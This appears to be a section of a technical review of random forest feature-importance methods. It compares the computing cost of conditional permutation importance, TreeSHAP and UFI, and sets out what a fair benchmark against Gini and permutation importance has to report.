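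Conditional permutation importance needs about as many passes as the ordinary score, but the software must also select the features to condition on and build the grid for each tree. The R package permimp tests the pairs of features separately for every tree, so the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and 500 trees require about 2.5 million tests. If each test tabulates 10,000 in-bag observations, the tests alone take about 25 billion steps.

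### TreeSHAP

A direct calculation of the Shapley values that SHAP uses would have to consider every subset of the features, and 100 features have about $10^{30}$ subsets. TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Scott Lundberg and colleagues developed for tree ensembles, uses the structure of the trees to avoid this. Its running time for one observation is

$$O(T\,L\,D^2),$$

where $L$ is the maximum number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the maximum depth. The number of features does not appear in the formula.

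With 500 trees, each with 6,320 leaves and a depth of 15, TreeSHAP needs about 700 million steps per observation, or 7 trillion for all 10,000. The true figure is probably higher, because the deepest branch of a fully grown tree usually has more than 15 splits. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, needs about 1.2 million steps per observation, roughly 600 times fewer. TreeSHAP can therefore be fast for boosted trees but slow for a random forest with the same number of trees.

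Porvatov and colleagues say that TreeSHAP makes Shapley values practical at scale. For a forest, this requires limiting the size of the trees or the number of observations explained. If every leaf must hold at least 20 different observations, a tree has at most 316 leaves. With a depth of 10, the number of steps per observation falls to about 16 million. Debeer and Strobl cite evidence that stopping trees early in large samples saves computing time without much loss of accuracy.

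TreeSHAP also produces much more output than the two standard scores. In the example it returns a million values, one for each feature of each observation. To get a global ranking, analysts usually average the absolute values for each feature. If they need only this ranking, they can run TreeSHAP on a random sample of the observations, and a sample of 500 would cut the computation by a factor of 20.

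### Measured running times

Operation counts don't reflect how efficiently the software is written, which can affect running time more than the choice of method does. Li and Melikechi timed several ways of removing the bias toward features with many values. Each forest had 100 trees and considered all 50 features, half of them binary, at every split. The table gives the average time in seconds over five runs.

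| Method | 250 observations | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forest | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| Noise added once | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 14.8 |
| New noise for each tree | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| UFI | 0.9 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 49.3 | 184.2 |
| Conditional inference forest | 88.0 | 181.9 | 362.8 | – | – | – |

The conditional inference forest took about 300 times as long to run as the plain forest, and Li and Melikechi stopped running it above 1,000 observations. Its running time doubled each time the sample size doubled, so 8,000 observations would have taken about 48 minutes if the trend had continued.

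Adding noise made the forest about 60% slower. Generating 200,000 random numbers for 8,000 observations takes a tiny fraction of the extra six seconds. The more likely cause is the split search, because an ordinary binary feature has one possible cut, while a feature whose values are all different has thousands.

UFI, which scores splits with out-of-bag observations, took three times as long as the plain forest with 250 observations and 20 times as long with 8,000. The slowdown is probably due more to the program than to the method. In principle, the method only needs to pass each tree's out-of-bag observations down that tree once, about 300,000 passes in total for 8,000 observations. But UFI's time almost quadrupled from 4,000 to 8,000 observations, which would make sense if the program checked every node against every observation instead of following each observation down the tree. If so,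 a faster implementation could remove most of the difference.

Debeer and Strobl sped up conditional permutation importance by reprogramming it. On data for 310 protein fragments, with times averaged over 15 forests of 1,000 trees, their package permimp was more than ten times faster than the package party and gave similar scores. It saves time partly by skipping the shuffle in any grid cell whose observations all end up in the same leaf. They still expect conditional importance always to be slower than the two standard scores, and warn that it may be too slow for selection procedures that recompute the scores many times.

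Ten years earlier, Nicodemus and colleagues had found the conditional score too demanding to compute for large data sets. Their data had only 12 features. They computed the ordinary scores from 5,000 trees and all 2,000 observations, but the conditional score from 500 trees and a random subset of 500 observations. The conditional scores of X5 and X6, the strong uncorrelated features, varied a lot between data sets, and they suggested that the size of the trees was responsible. The smaller samples and forests could also have contributed, so the results are not a fair comparison of how much the two kinds of score vary.

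### Why new methods are compared with the two scores

Gini importance is a convenient baseline because it is computed as the forest is trained and requires no further choices. Permutation importance takes more computation but applies to any model, so researchers can use it to compare a random forest with a neural network. Both scores are available in standard software, and most readers know roughly how to interpret them.

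Larger methods also use these scores. Recursive feature elimination computes a new set at every step, and Boruta computes one in every run. Porvatov and colleagues also mention GENIE3, which infers gene networks. It predicts each gene from all the others with a separate tree ensemble and uses the importance scores as evidence of links. Thousands of genes require thousands of ensembles, so a score that doubles the computing time for each one is a serious disadvantage. A new score can be useful here just by giving similar results in less time.

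A new method can also beat a baseline because the baseline has a known flaw. In Li and Melikechi's simulations with equal numbers of continuous and binary features, XGBoost's importance scores ranked informative features above noise features more often than uncorrected Gini importance did in all four settings. In the simplest setting, the rate was 0.86 for XGBoost and 0.80 for Gini importance. Most of XGBoost's apparent advantage came from Gini importance's bias toward continuous features. After Li and Melikechi added a little noise to the binary features, the random forest reached 0.94, and it beat XGBoost in all four settings.

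On mixed data, a new method should therefore have to beat a corrected version of Gini importance. The comparison should also include ordinary permutation importance, because it gives noise features an average score of zero when the features are independent. Li and Melikechi did not include it for standard forests in either the simulations or the timings. Computing time was not an obstacle, since by the formula above, one shuffle per tree would have taken about 15 million passes with 8,000 observations.

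The result can also depend on whether the task is to rank features or to select them. Li and Melikechi used the same scores to select features while controlling the share of false discoveries. With uncorrected Gini importance, the procedure selected all 25 continuous features, 80% of which were noise, and none of the binary ones, so it missed half of the informative features. XGBoost with added noise was the best overall at selection, although adding noise had not improved its ranking and the random forest with added noise had ranked the features better.

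### What a fair comparison must state

"Permutation importance" is too vague a name for a baseline because the per-tree and forest-level versions can rank features differently. The forest's settings also matter. Li and Melikechi compared rankings using each package's default settings but compared running times using matched settings, so the two sets of results describe different forests.

Debeer and Strobl argue that analysts should choose mtry and the other settings to give the best predictions before they compute any importance scores. Analysts should also check that the forest predicts better than chance, because a feature's importance to a bad model is of little interest. Researchers who use a random forest as a baseline should tune it too. If they tune only the model behind their new method and leave the forest at its defaults, any advantage they measure may come from the tuning.

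Both methods should also score the same observations. If one uses training data and the other uses test data, a difference in their results may reflect overfitting rather than the methods themselves.

The loss function can change the result as well. Suppose shuffling a feature lowers the forest's probability for the true class from 0.9 to 0.6. With two classes, the prediction is still correct, so the misclassification error does not change. The log loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. A new method based on log loss could give this feature a high score while forest-level permutation importance based on misclassification gives it zero.

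Researchers should report the number of shuffles and seeds because random variation limits how closely two methods' scores can agree. Suppose random seeds account for 10% of the variance among one method's scores and 20% among the other's. Even if the two methods would agree perfectly with unlimited trees, their expected correlation with independent seeds is √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85. Researchers can check for this variation by rerunning the baseline with a new seed and comparing the two sets of scores. If both methods score the same forest, shared errors can instead make their agreement look too high.

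Agreement between two methods means little unless they estimate the same quantity. When features are correlated, permutation importance differs from the effect of refitting, even if both are estimated perfectly. SHAP values differ in a more basic way, because they measure how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. If a forest has overfitted a noise feature, that feature can have large SHAP values and a permutation importance of zero or less. Using the permutation score as the ground truth would make those SHAP values look like errors, although both measures are correct by their own definitions.

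A comparison of running times should give the software, the number of cores and the data set, and state whether the time includes growing the forest. In the example with 100 features, a method that scores features ten times faster than permutation importance makes the whole analysis only 1.7 times faster. Ideally, a method's running time and its agreement with permutation importance would come from the same data. Nembrini and colleagues measured the correlation between their scores and permutation importance on 3,186 DNA sequences with 180 binary features, but timed the methods on three other data sets, each with thousands of features or more.

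With a faster method, researchers can also grow more trees in the same time. If growing a tree and computing its importance scores takes a quarter as long, they can use four times as many trees, which halves the random error from seeds and shuffles. To account for this, they can give both methods the same total time and compare the resulting rankings over several seeds.
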